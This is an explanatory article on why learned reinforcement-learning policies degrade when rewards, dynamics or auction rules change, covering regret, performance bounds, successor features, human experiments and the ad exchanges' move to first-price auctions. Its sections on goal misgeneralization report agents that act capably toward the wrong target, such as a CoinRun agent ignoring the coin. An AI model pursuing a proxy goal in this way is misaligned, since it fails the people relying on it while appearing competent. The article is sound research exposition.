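# Why changing reward or market structure can make a learned policy degrade, and how adaptive agents respond

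## What does a learned policy take for granted, and what can change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions, including other agents, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Companies and researchers use learned policies to buy advertising, trade securities, time traffic lights, steer robots and play games. Training fits a policy to how success was scored, how the environment responded and who the rivals were during training. Any of these can change once the policy is in use, so a policy that made money in one season can lose money in the next even if its code hasn't changed. Researchers study this problem under several names, including non-stationary reinforcement learning and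 distribution shift.

### A bidding agent and its decision process

Websites sell advertising slots in automatic auctions, and advertisers leave the bidding to software because no person could keep up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bidding agent that divides the day into 24 hourly steps. At each step the agent receives the state, which consists of its remaining budget, the hour, and statistics such as clicks and cost. Its action is to set a bidding formula to one of a hundred levels, and the formula then sets the bid for every slot on offer that hour. The reward is the value of the purchases won. The next state depends partly on the action, since high bids drain the budget, and partly on things outside the agent's control, such as how many people are browsing. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

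An agent that maximized only the current hour's reward would tend to spend its whole budget in the morning. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. The return usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

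A Markov decision process writes all this as a tuple $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$: the possible states, the possible actions, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the reward $r(s, a)$ and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that bears on the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a starting state $s$ is the expected return, where $r_0$ is the first reward, $r_1$ the next, and so on:

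$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value in every state. Training uses samples of experience to search for $\pi^*$ or a policy close to it.

Neither $p$ nor $r$ carries a date. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, lists this as one of two assumptions behind the proofs that standard algorithms converge to the optimal values (the other is that rewards stay within bounds). Q-learning, one of those algorithms, shows why it matters. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows each action, and after every step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what has just happened:

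$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The estimate is in effect a running average, so after a change it mixes old rewards with new ones and describes neither environment accurately. Suppose an action used to give a reward of 1 and now gives 0, and no later rewards depend on it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its estimate is still 0.35 after ten more tries. That error shrinks as the agent keeps trying the action, but an action that used to be bad and is now the best keeps its low estimate for as long as the agent avoids it. Many policies in use have stopped learning because their operators froze the parameters after training.

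Whether something counts as a change depends on what the state contains. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. Their positions change, but the decision process stays the same unless they start to move by a different rule. Similarly, prices that rise every evening do not change the decision process for a bidder whose state includes the hour. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generalizes this point. If the state includes time itself, any process with changing rewards and dynamics becomes a fixed process that the agent only partially observes. This is useful for proofs but does not help a bidder much, because no one can learn from experience what happens on a date that occurs only once.

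### Where the market enters

Market structure means the rules and participants that turn bids into trades and prices. It determines much of $p$ and $r$ for a bidding agent.

The price rule is one example. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, while in a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) models a bidder whose budget shrinks by each payment, $B_{t+1} = B_t - z_t$. For an agent that seeks profit, the payment $z_t$ therefore affects both the reward and the dynamics, because it reduces the budget left for later auctions. A fee on each purchase would have the same two effects. The price rule also determines which bids are sensible. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) notes that bidding the slot's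 true value to the bidder is no longer the best strategy in a first-price auction. A bidder that wins this way pays the full value and makes no profit.

Market structure also includes the information bidders receive. *Adaptive Bidding Policies* assumes full-information feedback, in which the bidder learns the highest rival bid whether it wins or loses, and cites Google Ad Manager as an exchange where this holds. An exchange that reported only wins and losses would give the same bidder much less to learn from. As for participants, the economics survey notes that a platform runs thousands of bidding agents at once, and each agent's bids are part of every other agent's environment.

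A policy may receive almost none of this as input. Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained an agent to pace a budget in second-price auctions. Its inputs are eight numbers: the remaining budget and its forecast, the time and traffic elapsed, the rate of spending, the last bid, the predicted click rate and the original budget. They do not include the price rule or the number of rivals. If the exchange switched to first-price auctions, the change could affect these inputs only indirectly, for instance by draining the budget faster than planned.

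### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Wibowo and colleagues make it precise by splitting a single step of interaction into factors, where $o$ stands for what the agent observes of the state:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the mechanism behind at least one of five factors: the starting state, the observation, the action, the next state or the reward. The action factor can change without any learning, for example when engineers round the policy's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware. The definition is narrower than everyday use of the word. A policy trained on old records may bid higher than anyone in those records did and so end up in unfamiliar situations, but they do not count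 that as a shift because nothing in the world has changed.

In the bidding example, the reward can change while the market stays the same. *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025) mentions an advertiser whose product margins change, so that a slot is worth more or less to it while rival bids stay the same. The dynamics change when the same bid starts to win less often. Observations change when the click data start arriving an hour late. The set of available actions changes when the exchange introduces a minimum bid. A subtler change keeps the actions but alters their effects, as when a bid of 10 switches from a price per click to a price per thousand views. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classes this as a change in action semantics.

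Changes also differ in how they unfold. An abrupt change divides time into regimes, periods within which rewards and dynamics stay roughly the same. Gradual change has no clear boundaries. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models it with a hidden parameter that drifts like a noisy sine wave and changes the dynamics as it moves. When regimes recur, as holiday seasons do, old experience becomes useless and later becomes useful again. Theorists have to assume some limit on how conditions change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* notes that if they could change arbitrarily at every moment, there would be no consistent signal to learn from.

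An agent may not be able to see that its environment has changed. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated tasks in which the experimenter chooses how much to tell the agent about a change. In one, the agent crosses a frozen lake and moves in the intended direction with some probability, which drops when the ice becomes more slippery. The agent may be told nothing, told that the ice has changed, or also told by how much. Without this information, it has to rely on its own observations, which can mislead it. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera now shows a mirror image. It still sees "left" at the start 70 per cent of the time, and can detect the mirroring only through its own movements.

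Some changes stay hidden even while the agent acts. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies changes that don't affect what happens under the current policy, so only deliberate experiments can reveal them. Suppose a bidder always bids 5 in first-price auctions and learns only whether it won. Its strongest rival used to bid 12 and now bids 7. The bidder still loses to that rival, so its records look the same and it never discovers that a bid of 8 would now win.

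The last distinction concerns the cause. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls a change passive if it does not depend on the agent's behaviour, active if it does, and hybrid if both kinds of influence are at work. For markets and games a finer division by cause is more useful:

- Outside events. Padakandla's example is an agent that sets the green phases at a road junction, where the inflow of cars varies with the time of day and with special events in the city.
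- The policy's own deployment. An advertiser's agent finds a group of eager customers and shows them the same advertisement until they stop clicking.
- An opponent. A rival works out that the agent always bids 10 in second-price auctions and takes to bidding 9.99, so that the agent wins and pays nearly its full bid.
- Other learners. Many bidding agents train at the same time, each for its own advertiser, and together they push up the price that all of them pay.

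The case of other learners has a neat expression in symbols. Write $a$ for the agent's own action and $b$ for the joint action of all the others, who follow the policy $\mu$. The reward that the agent experiences is an average over what the others do:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s)\; r(s,a,b)$$

As long as $\mu$ stays fixed, the agent can treat the others as part of the environment and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Once they learn, $\mu$ changes, and $r(s,a)$ and the dynamics change with it, even though the auction rules stay the same.

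The cause determines whether old data can be used to test a new policy. If the inflow of cars does not depend on the traffic light, an engineer can replay last month's inflow against a new policy and get a fair test. Replaying recorded bids is not a fair test when rivals react to the agent, because they would have bid differently under a different policy.

### A harder world or an unsuited policy

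People say that a policy has degraded when its return falls. But return can fall for two quite different reasons: the new world may offer less to everyone, or the policy may no longer suit it. Regret isolates the latter. It is the best return attainable in an environment minus the return of the policy in question, in that same environment:

$$R_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}}(\pi)$$

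An invented second-price auction shows the difference. A slot is worth 10 dollars to the bidder, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars. The bidder has learned to always bid 10 dollars, which is optimal. It wins half the auctions and pays 5 dollars on average when it wins, for a profit of 250 dollars per 100 auctions. The table shows what happens to this fixed policy when one thing changes at a time.

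| World | Profit from bidding 10 | Best attainable profit | Fall from the old profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rival bid now between 0 and 40 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| First-price rule | 0 | 125 (bid 5) | 250 | 125 |
| Slot now worth 20 | 750 | 1,000 (bid 20) | −500 | 250 |

Against stronger rivals the profit halves and there is nothing to fix, because bidding the slot's value is still the best policy. The first-price rule wipes out the whole profit, but only half of that loss comes from bad bidding; even the best bidder would earn 125 less than before. In the bottom row the profit triples while the policy leaves 250 dollars on the table, more than in any other row, and an operator who watches only the profit would be delighted. In general the fall splits into two parts:

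$$V_{\text{old}}(\pi) - V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \left[V^{*}_{\text{old}} - V^{*}_{\text{new}}\right] + \left[R_{\text{new}}(\pi) - R_{\text{old}}(\pi)\right]$$

The left bracket measures how much harder the environment has become, and the right bracket measures how much less the policy suits it.

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) call the drop in a policy's return between the old environment and the new one "generalization error", and the return it misses in the new environment "generalization regret". Their maze experiment shows an unsuited policy. An agent has to fetch a key and open a door in one of three places. During training, the colour of the key and door always corresponded to the door's location, but in the test both were grey. The test mazes were no harder, yet the agent's regret rose from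 0.002 to 0.911, out of a maximum of 1. A second agent, trained on images without the colours, had no regret in either setting.

Much of the literature reports only the fall in reward, which is far easier to measure. For example, Wibowo and colleagues compile results for a simulated running robot whose return drops from 5,751 to 901 when noise disturbs its observations. Some of that loss would affect any controller, and the two figures don't show how much. Alarms that compare new rewards with old ones, such as the test in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), have the same limitation. In the auction above, such an alarm would sound when rivals became stronger, where retraining gains nothing, but not when the slot became more valuable, unless its operator had set it to report rises too.

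Estimating regret requires knowing what a good policy would earn in the new environment. Hüyük and colleagues train a new policy there and use it as a stand-in for the best one. Training takes computing time in a simulator, but in a live market it requires placing real bids, and conditions may change again before the new policy is ready.

The choice of benchmark also needs care. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, compares a policy with the optimal one from a chosen class, which has access to the true decision process and so bids correctly from the first auction after a change. No real agent can do that without being told, so some regret is unavoidable while it learns. *Learning to Bid* describes a common milder standard, static regret, which compares a learner with the best single policy for the whole period. When conditions keep changing, even that policy may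 be a poor one, and a learner can match it while doing badly in every regime. For changing environments, Run and Ding recommend dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each moment.

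## How much can performance fall, and which changes hurt most?

Two short calculations bound how much a fixed policy can lose, one for changed rewards and one for changed dynamics. Both assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A trading agent whose profit per step ranges from −50 to 50 dollars fits this scale if −50 dollars maps to 0 and 50 dollars maps to 1, so that one point represents 100 dollars.

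### The ceiling for rewards and for dynamics

If the dynamics stay the same and each reward changes by at most $e$, the policy still visits the same states with the same probabilities. Only the rewards it collects change, by at most $e$ at the first step, $\gamma e$ at the second after discounting, and so on.

$$|V_{\text{new}}(\pi) - V_{\text{old}}(\pi)| \;\le\; e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \cdots \;=\; \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

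At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step lowers performance by at most 1 point out of 100. The errors add up but don't compound, because a wrong reward at one step doesn't affect which state the agent reaches next.

Changed dynamics do have that influence. Their size is measurable as the total variation distance $d$ between the old and new probabilities of the next state, which is the share of probability that has moved from some next states to others. If an agent used to stay in a good state for certain and now stays there with probability 0.99, then $d = 0.01$. Write $p(s' \mid s)$ for the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the policy's old and new value over all starting states. With rewards unchanged, the gap at one state splits into two parts:

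$$V_{\text{old}}(s) - V_{\text{new}}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s) - p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s)\right] V_{\text{old}}(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s) \left[V_{\text{old}}(s') - V_{\text{new}}(s')\right]$$

In the left sum a share $d$ of the probability has moved, and the worst move is from the best possible state to the worst, a drop of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The right sum is an average of gaps, so it can't exceed $\Delta$. Hence $\Delta \le \gamma d/(1-\gamma) + \gamma \Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

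$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the part of the simulation lemma that covers differences in dynamics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, where it compares the real environment with an agent's imperfect model of it. The same algebra applies when comparing last year's market with this year's.

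The formula has a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because one wrong turn can cost the whole future. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$ it gives a ceiling of 99 points out of 100, which is hardly a ceiling. Lobel and Parr found where the slack comes from. The recursion in effect lets another 1 per cent of the probability go astray at every step, so that after 150 steps it has lost track of 150 per cent. They follow the overlap between the old and new distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-d)^t$ remains. Summing over time gives a bound that covers both kinds of error at once (they write it with the sum of absolute differences in probability, which equals $2d$):

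$$|V_{\text{new}}(\pi) - V_{\text{old}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

With $e = 0$ and $d = 0.01$, the ceiling falls from 99 to 49.75. It can't be lowered further, because a simple environment reaches it. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. After the change, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no way out. Its value now satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V$, so $V$ drops from 100 to 50.25, a loss of 49.75. Lobel and Parr interpret this as a stronger discount, since the agent's value is what it would be in the original environment with a discount factor of 0.9801.

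The performance lost to such a trap depends heavily on how far ahead rewards count. In the table, the reward error and the trap probability both stay at 1 per cent, and only the discount factor changes.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Most a reward error of 0.01 can cost | Cost of a 1% trap (tight bound) | Loose bound for the same trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
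| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 909 | 9,990 |

The reward error reduces performance by 1 per cent of the maximum in every row. The trap reduces it by 8 per cent of the maximum in the first row and 91 per cent in the last. The loose bound is nearly right for short horizons and small changes, where Lobel and Parr show it to be the best straight-line approximation, but it is far too loose for long horizons.

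Whether the agent can recover from an accident matters at least as much. Suppose the 1 per cent accident sends it to the zero-reward state for a single step and then it returns. The distance $d$ is still 0.01, but the value is now 99.02, a loss of about 1 point, compared with 50 for the trap. Similarly, an exchange that sometimes suspends a bidder for an hour and one that sometimes closes the bidder's account permanently could have the same $d$ from the old exchange. So $d$ alone is a poor guide to the damage, and an engineer trying to identify the most harmful changes should look first for irreversible ones.

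### Why an old optimal policy can lose twice as much

The bounds so far limit the fall in a policy's value, not its regret. Regret can be larger than the fall, because the best rival policy may have improved while the old one got worse. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that was optimal before the change and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the one that is optimal after it. Adding and subtracting their values in the old world gives

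$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \left[V_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})\right] + \left[V_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}})\right] + \left[V_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - V_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ was the best policy in the old world. Each outer bracket is the difference in one policy's value between the two worlds, so the bound above applies to it. The regret is therefore at most twice the bound, or $2e/(1-\gamma)$ when only the reward changes.

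A problem with only two actions can reach that figure. Both actions originally gave a reward of about 0.50 per step, with the first slightly higher, so the agent always takes the first. If the rewards change to 0.49 for the first action and 0.51 for the second, the agent's value falls by 1, from 50 to 49, while the best attainable value rises to 51, so its regret is 2.

A change in dynamics can open a wider gap between the agent's policy and the best one. Suppose each action used to carry a 1 per cent risk of the permanent trap and had a value of 50.25. The risk of the agent's usual action then rises to 2 per cent, and the risk of the other falls to zero. Each action's transition probabilities have changed by only 0.01, but the value of the agent's policy falls by 17 points to about 34. The other action is now worth 100, so the regret is about 66.

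### What training left in memory

All of this assumes that the agent goes on acting exactly as before. An agent that revises its choices when it learns of a change may lose less, and how much less depends on what it stored. Four kinds of memory are common:

- A bare policy holds only the action to take in each state. News about rewards has nothing in it to act on, and improvement has to come from further training.
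- Action values hold the expected return of each action, as in Q-learning. Rewards and dynamics are both in there, but already summed into a single number.
- Successor features hold predictions of what each action leads to, separately from what those things are worth.
- A model holds the dynamics and the rewards themselves, so the agent can plan afresh, at a cost in computation every time it does.

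Successor features need some explaining. They grew out of the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a computational study of brain and behaviour, credits to Dayan. For every pair of states it stores $M(s,s')$, the discounted number of future visits to $s'$ when starting from $s$ and following the current policy. *Reward Bases* derives the value from it by regrouping the discounted sum of rewards:

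$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s')$$

This replaces the earlier ceiling for reward changes with an exact value. If the reward in state $s'$ changes by some amount, the policy's value from state $s$ changes by that amount times $M(s,s')$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted visits in each row of $M$ add up to 100. Losing a reward of 1 in a state that accounts for half a visit lowers the policy's value by 0.5. A reward change in a state the policy never enters doesn't affect its value, though regret may rise if the reward there has increased.

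A real task has too many states to count visits to each one, so successor features count features of states instead. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* writes the reward as a weighted sum of features $\phi$ with weights $w$, and the action value follows:

$$r_{t+1} = \phi(s_{t+1})^{\top} w, \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} \phi(s_{t+1+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

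For a bidding agent, the features might be purchases of each product, and the weights might be the profit on each product. When a product's margin changes, the agent changes one weight, which immediately updates every action value.

### One maze, two changes

A small invented maze illustrates the four memories. From the start, an agent can go left into room L, which leads to box A and a prize of 10, or right into room R, which leads to box B and a prize of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and going right is worth 4.5, so all four agents go left. If the features are the contents of the two boxes, going left has $\psi = (0.9, 0)$, going right has $\psi = (0, 0.9)$, and the weights are $w = (10, 5)$.

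Now the prize in box A shrinks to 2. The agent discovers this when someone places it in room L instead of at the start and it walks to the box. An agent with successor features sets $w = (2, 5)$ and recomputes the value of going left as 1.8 and right as 4.5, so it goes right on its next run. An agent with a model reaches the same answer by planning. The agent with action values has corrected its estimate for room L, but its value for "left at the start" is still 9. At a learning rate of 0.1, it must go left from the start ten more times before that value drops below 4.5.

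Now suppose the original prizes are back but the passages are swapped, so that L leads to B and R leads to A. The agent again discovers the change from inside the two rooms. The weights haven't changed, and the predictions for the two rooms are now right. But the prediction for "left at the start" is still $(0.9, 0)$, because the agent hasn't gone left from the start since the swap. It goes left expecting 10 and finds 5. Only the model connects the new passage to the choice at the start, because it stores each passage separately.

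| Stored in memory | Prize reached on the first run after A shrinks to 2 | Prize reached on the first run after the passages swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | 2 | 5 |
| Action values | 2 | 5 |
| Successor features | 5 | 5 |
| Model | 5 | 10 |

Repetition may not help the agent with action values in the right-hand column, because its estimate for going left falls only towards 4.5, which is also its outdated estimate for going right. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* makes the general point that model-free methods have to relearn their policy when the dynamics change.

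A third change affects only the reward, which successor features should handle, but they fail here because a successor memory depends on the old policy as well as on the old dynamics. Suppose the original maze also had a second passage, from room R to a box C. The box was empty during training, so the trained policy always turned to B. A prize of 20 then appears in C, and the agent finds it from inside room R. The stored prediction for going right describes what the old policy did from there, and that policy never went to C. The new weight of 20 is therefore multiplied by zero, going right still looks worth 4.5, and the agent passes up a prize worth 18 from the starting point.

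### The same changes put to people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested these changes on people. In their first experiment, 58 people learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later pictures, after the experimenters had swapped either the final rewards or the links leading to them. When asked again which opening picture they preferred, people shifted their preference in both cases, but more when the rewards had changed. This fits a mixture of two strategies, since an agent relying only on a successor representation would not have reacted to the swapped links at all, and a planner with an accurate model would have adapted equally well to both changes. In a second experiment, people chose their own route, and a large reward then appeared at an ending they had learned to avoid. They did about as badly as with changed links, which is the weakness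 shown in box C.

This last finding has held up less well. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people on a longer version of the task, with ten states and four routes, set in either a virtual apartment or a virtual bar. Among the 130 lighter drinkers in the apartment, the gap between adapting to changed rewards and adapting to changed links was even wider than before. They readily changed route when a reward changed, but when the links changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where switching was pointless. Yet they adapted just as well to a new reward in a place they had hardly ever visited as to any other new reward.

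Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people predict where they would end up by wandering at random rather than by following their habits. People could have learned these predictions in the opening trials, when everyone had to walk each route once. In the maze above, an agent with such predictions would expect to reach B and C equally often from room R. It would value going right at $0.45 \times 5 + 0.45 \times 20 = 11.25$, more than the 9 on the left, and would find the prize. Musial and colleagues reached this explanation after seeing the data, and a planner that is slow to learn new links fits the data nearly as well. Whichever explanation is right, an artificial agent that makes its predictions under a varied policy can still use them after changes that would make predictions from a narrow policy fail.

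### When the dynamics drift

The experiments in *Fast and Slow Successor Features* suggest that successor features are still worth storing when dynamics change, at least when the change is gradual and the agent keeps learning. In one task, an agent looks for a box in a four-room building whose floor varies in slipperiness, so it sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose. In the others, simulated bodies, including a humanoid, learn to walk or run while their mass drifts.

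The method keeps several copies of the successor features' parameters. Learning changes only the fastest copy, and after each step every copy moves a little towards its neighbours. Writing $\theta_k$ for the parameters of a copy in the middle of the chain,

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta_k\left[g_{k-1,k}(\theta_{k-1} - \theta_k) + g_{k,k+1}(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k)\right]$$

where $g$ sets how strongly neighbours pull on each other and $\eta_k$ is smaller for the slower copies. The slow copies thus hold a long average over past conditions, and they draw the fast one back when a brief spell of heavy limbs has pushed it too far.

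Agents with this kind of brake earned more reward than agents that periodically reset part of their network to keep it able to learn from new data. The brake worked better on successor features than on action values under moderate and severe drift, but action values worked best under mild drift. The competing agents still earned less when given larger networks. All agents faced the same drifting bodies, so the differences come from their policies rather than from a harder environment.

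The agents' different experience explains the apparent conflict with the maze. In the maze, the agent never walked from the start after the passages moved, so its predictions could not improve. The walking agents constantly went through complete runs, in conditions that tended to return, and their main problem was retaining what they had learned. It is doubtful that the same brake would help after a sudden and permanent change, since it also holds the agent to what it learned before. The tests averaged only five training runs per method, and the technique does not work with Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each parameter's updates and so blurs the difference between fast and slow learning.

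### The right skill for the wrong target

Unlike the maze agents, which pursued the right goal, a trained policy can learn the wrong one. The mistake can go unnoticed as long as both goals are in the same place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

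This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little in the new environment because it still acts capably, but as if for a different reward. This differs from an ordinary failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. It also differs from a badly written reward, because the reward for the coin was correct throughout and only the coin's starting position changed. Running right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training, so training did not favour either on reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

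The agent had learned two different wrong targets in one training run. Like many agents, it had an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each situation. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall, but this one continued through it in all 114 cases where it got there. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's values would therefore have been wrong.

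An agent can learn the wrong target even if it doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another of their games, the agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. A bidder could have the same fault. If it was trained while clicks reliably led to purchases, it might keep buying clicks efficiently after they no longer did, and its spending and click rate would look healthy.

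More variety in training helps, but the amount needed differs considerably between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the agent seeks cheese in a corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that found the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without any reward information from them.

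Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a little variety in training can fail. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two targets can be distinguished on only 2 per cent of training levels, a policy with the wrong target may score 0 on those levels and still lose only 0.02 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.05 of it, it may produce this policy. If the targets can be distinguished on 95 per cent of the levels the policy meets in use, it loses up to 0.95 on average.

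The argument shows only that the failure is possible, so the researchers also trained agents in three grid mazes. In two of the mazes, the failure persisted until about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished the intended target from the wrong one, and in the third until about 1 per cent did. Results improved when training favoured levels where the agent's regret was high, because a policy with the wrong target has high regret exactly where the targets differ. The researchers prove that a policy trained almost perfectly in this way stays near the optimum for any mix of the levels considered. The method still failed when levels that distinguished the targets were too rare to turn up. In the keys-and-chests maze, one version did worse than ordinary training because the best attainable return, which is needed to calculate regret, was hard to estimate.

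### Old targets under new rewards

An agent can still prefer its old target after being retrained on the right one, as Brown and Young (2026) show in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on a second object. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, mostly combinations it had never met, and counted how often it reached each one first.

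The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would prefer in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Features of the first target still had some influence on the agent's choices after the second round of training, even when they were not part of the new target. When the two targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, retraining strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

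Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of weights on its features. Training raises the weights of the current target's features until that target is valuable enough. In an invented example, a value of 4 is enough and, for simplicity, all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross from zero gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. A red diamond then starts with a value of 2 because it is red, so retraining on it adds only 1 each to red and diamond. The red diamond ends at 4, while the red cross, which no longer earns a reward, is worth $3 + 2 = 5$. Offered both, the agent would be more likely to choose the old target. This happens because retraining stops once the new target is valuable enough, whether or not the old target's value has fallen.

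The full model, fitted to 298 agents, predicted their preferences better than any alternative Brown and Young tried, including one that used only the last round of training. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences. All the agents shared one network design and one training algorithm, and each training sequence was run once. It is also not settled which features agents prefer. They usually chose shape over colour in these mazes, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

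## What happens to bidders when a market changes its rules?

Between 2017 and 2020, many of the exchanges that auction website advertising space changed from second-price to first-price auctions. The slots were worth as much to advertisers as before, but a bidding policy that had been optimal for years now made no profit. Sellers switched on different dates, so economists could compare prices under the new rule with prices where the old one still applied.

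### Why the exchanges switched

Publishers are websites that sell advertising space, and an impression is one showing of an advertisement. Advertisers usually hire a demand-side platform, a firm whose software bids for them on an exchange. In second-price auctions, publishers could see that winners had been willing to pay more than they did. The gap was sometimes as large as 70 per cent (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, 2021, revised July 2026). Sellers tried to capture the gap with price floors, minimum prices that software adjusted in real time. Advertisers suspected that some sellers set the floor after seeing the bids, so that the winner paid nearly its full bid anyway.

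Another reason for the move to first-price auctions was header bidding, in which a publisher offers the same impression on several exchanges and takes the best price. Han, Zhou and Weissman (2020), in *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions*, show how the highest bidder could then lose under second-price rules. Suppose the bids are 3 and 5 on one exchange, and 10 and 1 on another. The bidder offering 5 would pay 3 and the bidder offering 10 would pay only 1, so the publisher sells to the first. If winners pay their own bids, the bidder offering 10 gets the impression.

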